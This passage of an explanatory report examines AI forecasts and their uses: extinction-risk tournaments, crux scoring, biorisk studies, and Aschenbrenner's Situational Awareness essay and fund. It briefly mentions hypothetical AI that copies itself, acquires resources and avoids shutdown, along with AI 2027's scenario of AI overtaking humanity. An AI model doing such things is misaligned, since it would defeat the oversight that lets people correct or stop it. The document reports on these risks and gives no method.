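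The foundation's researchers corrected the forecast fairly soon. Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in August 2022, less than two years after circulating the draft. Davidson had a working version of his model by December 2021, according to a colleague who helped build it, though he spent another year on checks and feedback before publishing. By 2024 Cotra was leading Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra transformative AI crunch time*. When a forecast changes, a foundation can redirect next year's money more easily than a student can redirect a doctorate. Someone who read the draft in 2020 and started a six-year PhD, expecting to have 24 years to use it, would have finished in 2026 with about 14 years left before the corrected median.

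## Forecasting panels on extinction and biological risk, 2022 to 2025

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to found, began asking panels of people how likely AI and other dangers were to kill much or all of humanity. Its researchers already doubted that ordinary forecasting tournaments could guide decisions about such risks. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that tournaments were "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk", because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and few short-range events are a good guide to the long run.

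### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute's first large study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the economist explains that people debating policy on these risks rarely state the probability they start from. He and his colleagues wanted to give them reference figures to argue about.

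Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and again in teams that mixed the two. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say.

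| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Four months of discussion barely narrowed these gaps. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that "neither side materially moved the other's views".

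The experts were an unusual group. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of superforecasters. Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on the format people use. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, but the organisers had not tested this.

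Even so, the eightfold disagreement about extinction from AI affects some decisions but not others. Suppose a government will pay up to $1 million to save a life and counts only the 8 billion people now alive. Removing a hundredth of the extinction risk from AI would save about 300,000 lives on average by the superforecasters' figure, worth up to about $300 billion, and 2.4 million by the experts', worth up to about $2.4 trillion. The government should therefore fund a $10 billion research programme that achieved this whichever group it believes, but adopt a restriction on AI with the same effect and a cost of $1 trillion only if it believes the experts. In the tournament, both groups gave AI priority for extra resources.

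### Scores on AI milestones

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of them concerned AI systems' results on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared those results with the probabilities that each group had given them:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
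| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For the olympiad, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. Both groups did badly, though the experts' probabilities for the four results were on average about two and a half times as high as the superforecasters'.

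The experts' advantage disappears when all 38 questions are counted. On questions within the experts' own fields, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical member of either group did no better than a rule that always predicted no change. That rule worked well because many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, but it would have done very badly on AI. The AI questions are therefore worth looking at separately when choosing whom to believe about AI, although four results are limited evidence.

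A planner who relied on the superforecasters' expectations could have made serious mistakes. When the institute put their forecasts of computing prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090.

### The call for better benchmarks

The institute's best public example of the tournament influencing a decision is a grant programme. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy invited researchers to build new tests for AI agents, systems that can take actions such as running programs or searching the web. By July 2024 it had granted $25 million. The institute says the tournament partly inspired this call because forecasters expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and because their disagreement about the danger of AI did not depend on how fast benchmark scores rose.

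Open Philanthropy's call confirms the second reason more clearly than the first. It cites the tournament as a case where people broadly agreed on how fast benchmark scores would improve but drew different conclusions about the risks. It also cites the tournament and a follow-up study as preliminary evidence that harder, more realistic tests can change people's minds. Its main complaint was that existing benchmarks measured how well a chatbot answered self-contained questions, which reveals little about whether an agent could do a professional's job or carry out a serious crime.

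The finding about disagreement fits closely with what Open Philanthropy chose to fund. It wanted tests on which strong AI results would worry a sceptic and weak results would reassure a worried expert. To do this, a test had to reflect real work, include some tasks that clearly mattered, and show gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump from failure to success. Open Philanthropy was willing to accept tests that were slow, expensive or hard to grade.

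The tournament was probably one influence among several. The call begins with the surprising progress of GPT-4 and mentions critics of benchmarks and informal conversations with AI researchers. Cotra, who drafted most of it, had been working on AI forecasts for years. Karger commented on a draft, so the tournament's organisers could explain their results directly to the people making the decision. Open Philanthropy would quite likely have paid for better tests anyway, but the tournament gave it a specific reason to care whether a test could settle disagreements. This is a rare documented example of instrumental use, in Weiss's sense.

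The forecasters' errors did no harm here. They expected benchmark scores to rise fairly quickly, but the scores rose even faster. More accurate forecasts would have strengthened the case for the same grants by showing that new tests were needed sooner. The grants also carried a risk, because better tests might help developers build dangerous systems sooner. Open Philanthropy considered that risk and decided that the benefits were larger.

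### Eight weeks of argument about AI

In the follow-up study, eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 looking for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

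One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Such a finding would lead the sceptics to raise their estimate of catastrophe about tenfold, to 1%, but they thought it had only about a 1% chance of happening. AI's near-term economic effects and progress on many AI abilities were weak cruxes, though people argue about them constantly.

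Given these results, even very good benchmarks from Open Philanthropy may not bring the two sides to agreement before 2030. A test can still help someone who isn't trying to settle that argument, such as a company deciding whether a new model needs stronger safeguards.

The two groups' forecasts were closer over the longer run. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of AI severely damaging humanity within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. But the sceptics' median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. Both views support research into controlling AI, but that research is urgent only on the worried group's timeline.

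### Scoring a question by how much it would change a forecast

The institute scores possible cruxes by "value of information", which it uses to mean the expected change in someone's beliefs, not the expected gain in a decision.

There are several ways to calculate this. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, a paper that Karger co-wrote, use entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability x, the entropy in bits is:

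H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

This is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. Let p be someone's current probability for the event they ultimately care about, and q the chance that the answer to the crux will be yes. Let p₁ be their probability for the event after a yes, and p₀ their probability after a no. The value of the crux is the uncertainty that they expect its answer to remove:

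VOI = H(p) − qH(p₁) − (1 − q)H(p₀)

In the earlier software example, an auditor's report had a 20% chance of raising the company's estimate of an attack from 10% to 40%, and an 80% chance of lowering it to 2.5%. The company's uncertainty is 0.469 bits before the report and averages 0.329 bits afterwards, so the report scores 0.14 bits. That is 30% of the maximum, which a report would score if it established for certain whether an attack was coming.

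The score of 0.14 bits measures how much the report changed beliefs, so it is the same whatever the company can do about an attack. The report's value for the company's decision was $1 million if the fix cost $3 million, and nothing if the fix cost $9 million.

The expected fall in entropy equals the expected improvement in the logarithmic score. A question that scores well would therefore help people on average across all decision thresholds, but it may still be useless to a particular official.

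### The conditional-trees study

The institute used these scores to find out whether experts could suggest better questions than those already on forecasting websites. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, named events that would change that estimate, and then estimated the probability again, supposing those events had happened. The result was a "conditional tree", a diagram of the events and their effects on the probability of extinction. Interviewees could win $1,000 for suggesting one of the most valuable questions.

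The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of extinction. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, scoring each as a percentage of the highest possible value:

| Question | Source | Average score |
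|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes, movement or other basic rights | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that is seeking power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Pathogens capable of causing extinction become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
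| OpenAI's "superalignment" project succeeds | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| A computer passes a demanding Turing test | Forecasting sites | 0.27% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every popular question. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Among those due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could be due to chance.

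These differences are large, but the study was very small. Its eight superforecasters spent no more than a minute on each question and were estimating tiny probabilities many decades ahead. They were also sceptical of the danger, so the results may not apply to people who are worried about it. The website questions were at some disadvantage because their writers were not trying to predict extinction.

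McCaslin and colleagues go too far in arguing that an event that helps predict a policy-relevant outcome must itself be relevant to policy, in proportion to how well it predicts the outcome and how likely people are to observe it. The highest-scoring question is whether AI has already killed large numbers of people while the response failed. A yes would change almost anyone's beliefs, but it would come too late to prevent those deaths, and some of the best chances to prevent worse ones might also have passed. An official might get more from a lower-scoring question answered while safeguards were still cheap.

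The trees also show what an event would indicate about the risk, which may differ from how the event would change it. In a discussion of the results, a reader was surprised that experts thought extinction much more likely if AI first did serious but limited harm, since such a warning might frighten governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each of these questions. It added that the worried participants in its eight-week study had expected that a different kind of warning, with escalating deaths or damage, would lower the risk. Officials deciding how to respond to a warning need a separate forecast for each response, which the trees do not provide.

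### CruxBench

The interviews took a lot of work, so an obvious next step was to ask AI to suggest the questions. Dai and colleagues tested eight language models on 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket that had closed by March 2026. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed a crux that should have an answer within a 30-day period. Another AI system worked out the answer and when it had become known. The researchers then compared the average betting price in the 24 hours before that moment with the average in the 24 hours after it.

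They could see only what actually happened, not how the price would have moved if the crux had gone the other way. They therefore scored each crux by how far the price moved, using a formula that averages out to the value of information over many questions. With p as the price before and p′ as the price after, the score is:

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

A move from 50% to 60%, for example, scores 0.029 bits.

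More capable models proposed better cruxes, and their scores had a correlation of 0.90 with separate measures of ability. On average, cruxes from the better models also helped other forecasters predict the final outcome. But prices move all the time, and only the three best models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, did slightly better than a baseline of randomly chosen moments. Stronger models have appeared since. CruxBench has a big advantage over the conditional-trees study because it measures how people's beliefs changed instead of asking how they expect them to change. However, it can do this only for questions that people bet on and that close fairly soon, which rules out extinction.

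### Forecasts of biological risk

The institute's study of biological risk was closer to a decision that companies and governments face. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

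The median expert put this chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most experts expected models to reach that standard only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, a few months after the experts answered.

The experts also estimated the risk with safeguards in place. Their median estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%, if developers kept control of their models and made them resist misuse, and if the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Lowering the risk from 1.5% to 0.4% would save at least 1,100 lives a year on average. A government willing to spend $1 million to save a life could therefore justify spending $1.1 billion a year on these safeguards. This calculation needs the 0.4% estimate, because the other two don't show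 how much risk the safeguards would remove.

### A conditional forecast with the wrong date

A wrong date need not spoil a conditional forecast. Let c be the chance that models will have the ability by 2028. To simplify, suppose that the risk of an epidemic is 1.5% if they do and 0.3% if they don't. The overall risk is then:

1.5% × c + 0.3% × (1 − c)

A reader who put c at 10% in early 2025 would have calculated an overall risk of 0.42%. After learning that a model had already passed the test, they could replace the 10% with 100% and get 1.5%, without consulting the experts again. The error in the date would have hurt mainly people who planned around it, for example by delaying safeguards until 2029. It did little harm to readers of the published study, because by the time it came out they could learn that the condition had been met.

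But experts who were wrong about when a model would pass the test may also have misjudged what passing it would mean. If they thought the test was years out of reach, they may have pictured a model that passed it as a much more capable assistant in every way. Their 1.5% would then be an estimate for a more advanced system than o3, and would not be reliable for o3 itself.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

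A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 provided a more direct check. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use several language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people before the trial how many novices would complete all three of the most important tasks.

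| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of the whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters had underestimated AI's test scores, but they overestimated how much AI would help novices in this trial. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the largest errors. The trial is strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not raise novices' success rate to anywhere near 27%. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help, because if the groups were about equal in size, only four or five people succeeded in each. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

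The panel's forecasts of an epidemic also cast doubt on the earlier estimate of 1.5%. Parry and colleagues used a slightly broader definition, which included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, and they began their survey after o3 had matched the virologists. If passing the test raised the risk fivefold, their panel should have given a figure well above 0.3%, but its median was 0.3%. The comparison is rough because this panel included more superforecasters and different experts, but it suggests that people who saw the condition come true were less alarmed than the earlier experts had expected to be.

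After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it, and the median estimate was 0.7%. The panel thought this fivefold improvement in practical work would only about double the risk, though it is surely more worrying than a high score on a written test.

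The estimate of 1.5% therefore looks too high for the AI systems of 2025. Whether this matters depends on what the safeguards cost. Suppose the real risk was 0.7% without them and 0.3% with them. They would then save at least 400 lives a year on average, and the same government could justify spending $400 million on them instead of $1.1 billion. Safeguards costing $200 million a year would be worth buying by either estimate, but at $800 million they would be worth buying only if the earlier experts were right.

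The result also applies only to the models of one summer, so it will soon be out of date. The panel expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts are easier to use than a predicted date for an AI milestone, because a company or government can decide in advance what it will do if a new trial produces a much higher figure.

### Anthropic's decision on safeguards

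On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, including measures to stop people from using it to get help with biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but said it could not rule this out. The reasoning is the same as in the cost-loss model.

The Forecasting Research Institute did not publish the biological study until 1 July, so the published study can't have caused Anthropic's decision. Anthropic could have seen the results privately, since the experts had given their estimates months earlier. The institute says that it has worked with leading AI companies and that its research has affected important decisions about safeguards, but that it can't make most of the details public. Anthropic also had its own tests of the model and a policy, written well before the decision, that tied stronger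 protections to dangerous abilities, so it would probably have done the same without the forecasts.

An internal Anthropic document from before 22 May showing that the company used the institute's estimates to choose between safeguards would be good evidence of influence. So would a record of a company changing its plans after a briefing from the institute. Karger told Rodriguez that there is less evidence so far for the usefulness of subjective forecasts than for that of weather or economic forecasts. He thinks officials find it hard to rely on a number from a group of strangers, and much easier to rely on analysts who can explain what is driving the risk.

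## Situational Awareness, 2024

A single writer with a clear argument can reach officials faster than a panel of forecasters. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicted that the United States and China would race to control it.

At least two audiences could act on the essay, investors and national-security officials. Aschenbrenner introduced it on his website in an investor's terms, writing "Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI". Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reported that month that he had already founded an investment firm focused on AGI. But he also wrote at length about Chinese espionage and a government takeover of AI development, which were matters for Washington. Investors needed him to be right about growth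 and spending, while national-security officials needed him to be right about China, secrecy and what governments would do.

### What Aschenbrenner predicted

Aschenbrenner extended past trends, which he measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He expected the computation used in the largest training runs to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, about 3.2-fold, and better algorithms to add the same again. Together, these give tenfold growth a year. He expected a further gain from "unhobbling", which means letting a model use abilities it already has, for example by turning a chatbot into an agent. He estimated that four years of such growth had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student, and he expected another jump of that size by 2027.

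His main predictions were that:

- models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027 (his test for AGI), and superintelligence would follow by the end of the decade
- world investment in AI would rise from about $150 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2026, and reach trillions by the end of the decade
- a leading company's revenue from AI would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026
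- open models, which anyone can download, would fall far behind the best American ones, unless the laboratories let their secrets leak
- the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028

### Three audits

Nathan Delisle checked Aschenbrenner's numbers against public data in June 2025. He projected Aschenbrenner's trend forward from the computation used to train GPT-4 and compared newer models with it. xAI's Grok 3 had used about twice as much computation as projected, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models had used a third to a half of the projected amount. Investment, chip production and electricity use were close to the forecast. Revenue was several months behind it, and the largest known training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 chips instead of the expected 300,000. Delisle concluded that the evidence roughly supported the predicted pace.

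Unhobbling is the weak part of this audit. Delisle estimated its contribution at 0.2 to 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6-fold to eightfold, a range wide enough to fit almost any year of progress.

In March 2026, Jamie Harris had Anthropic's Claude check the essay's main claims against evidence from the web, and then had Google's Gemini criticise the results in two rounds. The clearest miss in the audit was the essay's revenue forecast, because no company's revenue was above $60 billion. One reader objected that being off by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, wasn't so bad, and Harris softened the wording. Another pointed out that the audit had neglected the race with China, arguably the essay's central subject, and Harris added a section on it.

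In June 2026 the owner of a website that tracks the essay's predictions graded eight of them. Three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to judge. Claude gathered the evidence for each grade and helped with the drafting, and the owner reviewed the sources and took responsibility for the grades. The owner also stated in advance what would change them. For example, the prediction about open models, graded "wrong", would go back to "open" if those models fell more than 18 months behind for two generations in a row.

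The three audits are not independent, because the June scorecard draws on the other two. The scorecard and Harris's audit also both relied on Claude, and part of what Claude graded was its own maker's revenue. There is no sign that this skewed the results, but Delisle's audit is the easiest to check because he shows his arithmetic.

### The predictions in late 2026

| Prediction | June 2026 scorecard | Late 2026 |
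|---|---|---|
| Models outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | On track | Borne out for much written and technical work |
| Computation and algorithms each improve about 3.2-fold a year | On track | On track |
| Spending heads for the trillions | On track, ahead of forecast | Ahead of forecast |
| $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026 | Behind, not graded | Missed by some months |
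| Open models fade | Wrong | Wrong so far |
| AI can do an AI researcher's work by 2027 | Open | Open, but much closer |
| US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open | Open |
| Explosive progress, then superintelligence | Too early | Too early |

Aschenbrenner's predicted growth rate has proved especially accurate. His tenfold figure was very close to Epoch AI's later estimate of 10.7-fold and much closer than Cotra's assumption, though he had four more years of data than she did.

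Situational Awareness forecast $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, which was, if anything, too low. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest up to about $740 billion between them in 2026. Some of that money has nothing to do with AI, but the forecast would be met if just over two thirds of it did.

Revenue was slightly behind Aschenbrenner's forecast. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). That is an annual rate of about $68 billion, and one more quarter of the same growth would bring it to about $100 billion. Aschenbrenner had expected revenue to double every six months, and Anthropic's was doubling slightly faster than that.

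The June scorecard left the AGI prediction open because nobody had shown AI doing research on its own from start to finish. AI's 2026 results in mathematics have largely removed that objection for that field. In AI research, Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. That share is far from all of the work, but Aschenbrenner's prediction has more than a year left, and his date no longer looks like the outlier it seemed in 2024.

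### The fund

Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, took its first money from investors in late 2024. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund returned 439% in the first half of 2026, according to 李's Chinese-language report *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*.

The fund's portfolio was more complicated than a bet on the companies that make AI chips. Its 13F, the quarterly form on which American funds disclose some of their holdings, listed positions totalling $13.68 billion at the end of March 2026 (*Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F*, 2026). Of that, $8.46 billion was in put options on semiconductor shares, which gain value when the shares fall. These figures count options at the value of the shares they cover, which is much more than the options cost. The fund also owned companies that supply AI with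 data centres, power and memory, including CoreWeave, Bloom Energy and Sandisk, and it bet against software companies such as Adobe. Few readers could have worked out this portfolio from the essay, so the fund's results also depended on judgments that the essay did not contain.

By July the fund had grown to $45 billion. It had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). Then memory-chip shares fell by about 30%. Banks demanded more collateral, the fund sold shares to raise it, and the sales pushed prices down further. Rival traders who had worked out what the fund owned bet that it would have to sell. At the end of the month Citadel, a much larger firm, bought most of the fund's public portfolio at more than 10% below market value.

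*Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026) puts the July loss at roughly $30 billion. Despite the headline, Roytburg reports that the sale fell through. The fund survived with about $10 billion, and Anthropic was still its largest private holding in November.

The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. An investor who put in $100 at the start of January had about $539 at the end of June and $189 at the end of September. One who put in $100 at the end of June had $35 left by the end of September.

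An investor can lose everything on a correct forecast. Suppose two investors know that a share will double within two years, but not that it will first fall by 30%. The first buys $100 worth without borrowing, and the holding drops to $70 before rising to $200. The second adds $300 of borrowed money to their own $100 and buys $400 worth. After the fall, these shares are worth $280, which is less than the debt. The lender will have sold them by then, so the second investor has nothing left when the price doubles. That investor also needed to know how far the price could fall on the way, which a forecast of AI in 2027 doesn't include.

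Aschenbrenner drew much the same lesson in his November letter to investors. He wrote that many of the firm's predictions had come true, but that it had also learned "how wrong we could be, and how merciless the market is".

The letter's figures stop just before another fall. Hedgeweek reports in *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* that by 30 September the fund had bought more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian data-centre company, and smaller stakes in similar firms. SharonAI fell 58% in October, which would have cost the fund about $255 million if it still held the shares. Nobody outside the fund knows whether it did. Beren (2026) warns in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* that the fund's filings leave out a good deal. Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share and had traded as low as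 $73.85 by the 25th. Aschenbrenner considers the fall in AI shares excessive and forecasts that the leading laboratories will be earning more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027.

### Why profit is only a private measure

Profit is the closest equivalent in these cases to the savings that meteorologists calculate for fruit growers and airlines. It is measured in dollars, and it is fairly easy to say what investors would otherwise have done, since most would have kept their money in other shares. A fund's trades also give outsiders some evidence of what its manager believes, which they can rarely check. But a forecaster who already owns the shares has a reason to exaggerate, because their price rises when readers rush to buy them.

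The fund's profit needs a benchmark before it can count in the essay's favour. A fair one would be a plain basket of AI companies' shares, bought in June 2024 without borrowing. If the basket did as well as the fund, the essay's broad forecast was enough to earn the profit, and the fund's borrowing and choice of shares added only risk. If the fund did much better even after July, Aschenbrenner knew something useful that was not in the essay.

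The larger difficulty is that one investor's profit can be another's loss. Someone who buys a share cheaply before a boom gains largely at the seller's expense, and Citadel's discount in July was a direct loss to the fund. Others can lose money too. Fortune (2026) reported that Jane Street, a trading firm with a stake in the fund, took a loss while preparing to issue $14.6 billion of bonds.

The public gains only if a forecast changes something outside the market, such as how soon a company builds a power station. Buying new shares from a company funds it directly. Buying existing shares from another investor gives the company no new money, though a higher share price makes it easier to raise some. Faster investment is good for the public only if faster AI development is good for the public. Aschenbrenner wrote that controlling systems much smarter than people was an unsolved problem and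 that failure could be catastrophic, so by his account a profitable investment could leave everyone else worse off.

A forecast is also most valuable to an investor while few people believe it, so Aschenbrenner gave up some of his advantage as an investor by publishing the essay for free. Publishing it gave officials a chance to act, though a public warning has no effect until the right people believe it.

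### The proposal for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for AGI. Aschenbrenner had described a similar programme, which he called "The Project", five months earlier. He argued that no start-up could handle superintelligence.

The evidence that his essay led to the recommendation is circumstantial. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a programme could work and how it could fail, reports that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years and that it "hit the mainstream" with the essay. Altman had suggested a Manhattan Project for AI to Musk in 2015. In an online discussion among effective altruists, one person thought the essay had probably influenced the commission, and another replied that the background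 work had begun before Aschenbrenner was involved. The commission's job is to assess risks from China, so it could also have thought of the comparison itself.

Drafts from before June 2024 would be the best evidence of whether the essay influenced the proposal. If the proposal was already in them, the essay made no difference to it, although it may have made Congress and the press readier to take it seriously. If the idea appeared only in the summer, that would suggest the essay directly shaped official advice, which forecasts rarely do.

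Congress had not set up the programme by late 2026. In October President Trump put the director of national intelligence in charge of a new AI task force, the Washington Examiner reported. That makes security officials more involved than they were, but the task force is not a project to build AGI.

Whether the advice was good depends heavily on whether China was racing. Readers who commented on Harris's audit saw little sign of this in early 2026. They thought China was spending little on AI compared with the United States, and one noted that Beijing was discouraging imports of an advanced Nvidia chip. If they are right, an American crash programme might start the race it was meant to win, a risk that OpenAI's founders had also neglected. Aschenbrenner's answer was that a lead of one or two years would give the United States time to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of a month or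 two would not. That argument works only if whoever leads is willing to use the time for safety, and a programme designed to race might not be willing to do so.

Some officials also had reason to doubt his date. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published on the national-security site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) argued that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. AI has since moved towards Aschenbrenner's date, but politics has followed his account less closely. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, another audit, found his forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. He had expected governments to treat AI as a security matter, but in the period the audit covers they made commercial deals and loosened export controls. Investors relied mainly on the more accurate forecasts about computing and energy, while officials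 also had to rely on the political ones.

### Open models and the advice to lock down the laboratories

Aschenbrenner's most urgent advice to officials was to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) and algorithmic secrets from China. He thought the laboratories were no more secure than ordinary start-ups, and wanted them at a minimum to take the precautions of a secretive trading firm such as Jane Street. To keep out a determined foreign government, he thought they would also need data centres that had no outside connection and were as physically secure as a military base, security clearances for researchers, and help from the state.

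*Situational Awareness* argued that secrecy could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more computing power, because it would put American laboratories years ahead. But according to the scorecard, by June 2026 the best open models, China's DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max, were only three to six months behind the best proprietary ones. The scorecard's owner argued that if anyone can download a model nearly as good within months, securing the original only delays a rival.

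Suppose, for illustration, that preventing the theft of a new model is worth $1 billion for every month until China has an equally good model anyway. Stopping the theft is worth $24 billion if open models are two years behind, but only $6 billion if they are six months behind. A $10 billion security programme makes sense only in the first case, while basic precautions costing $2 billion make sense in both. The error therefore weakens the argument for military-grade security much more than the argument for the precautions a careful trading firm would take.

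Aschenbrenner's defenders reply that the best models did stay proprietary. One commenter on the scorecard thought open models were still far behind in the ways that matter, and cited how much money investors were putting into the leading companies. This is a fair reading of part of his prediction. A lead of a few months could also matter a great deal if progress suddenly became much faster, as he expected, because a rival six months behind might then be several generations behind.

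Aschenbrenner's forecast can also be defended as conditional. He expected American laboratories to pull away unless their secrets leaked, and he predicted that the secrets would leak within 12 to 24 months. The laboratories did not adopt the security he wanted, so China's progress could mean that he was right about the leak. Testing this requires knowing how the Chinese developers caught up. Some of their improvements were real inventions, including some that Epoch AI identified in DeepSeek's work. They may also have trained their models on the answers of American ones, a practice known as distillation, which needs only access to a public product. Neither method requires espionage, and guarding the model weights would not have prevented either. Evidence of large-scale theft would restore much of his case, but none has come to light, though successful espionage might go undetected for years.

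Others who worried about China reached the opposite conclusion about open models. An article in the Daily Caller (2025) argued that Beijing was trying to spread cheap AI around the world, and that the United States should respond by embracing open source. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also promoted open models. An official who had accepted Aschenbrenner's forecast that open models would fade might have left them to China.

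Open models may still fall behind because of US export controls. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such computing power. If the gap then widens to years, Aschenbrenner's forecast will have come true late, and more because of export controls, which he also supported, than because of secrecy.

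## AI 2027, published in 2025

Ten months after *Situational Awareness*, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published a forecast with a similar date, written as a story. In *AI 2027*, he and four co-authors described how AI might overtake people by the end of 2027 and then either kill them or leave a small group in charge of everything. Readers had reason to take the story seriously because much of a similar one Kokotajlo had written earlier had come true.

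### The 2021 forecast

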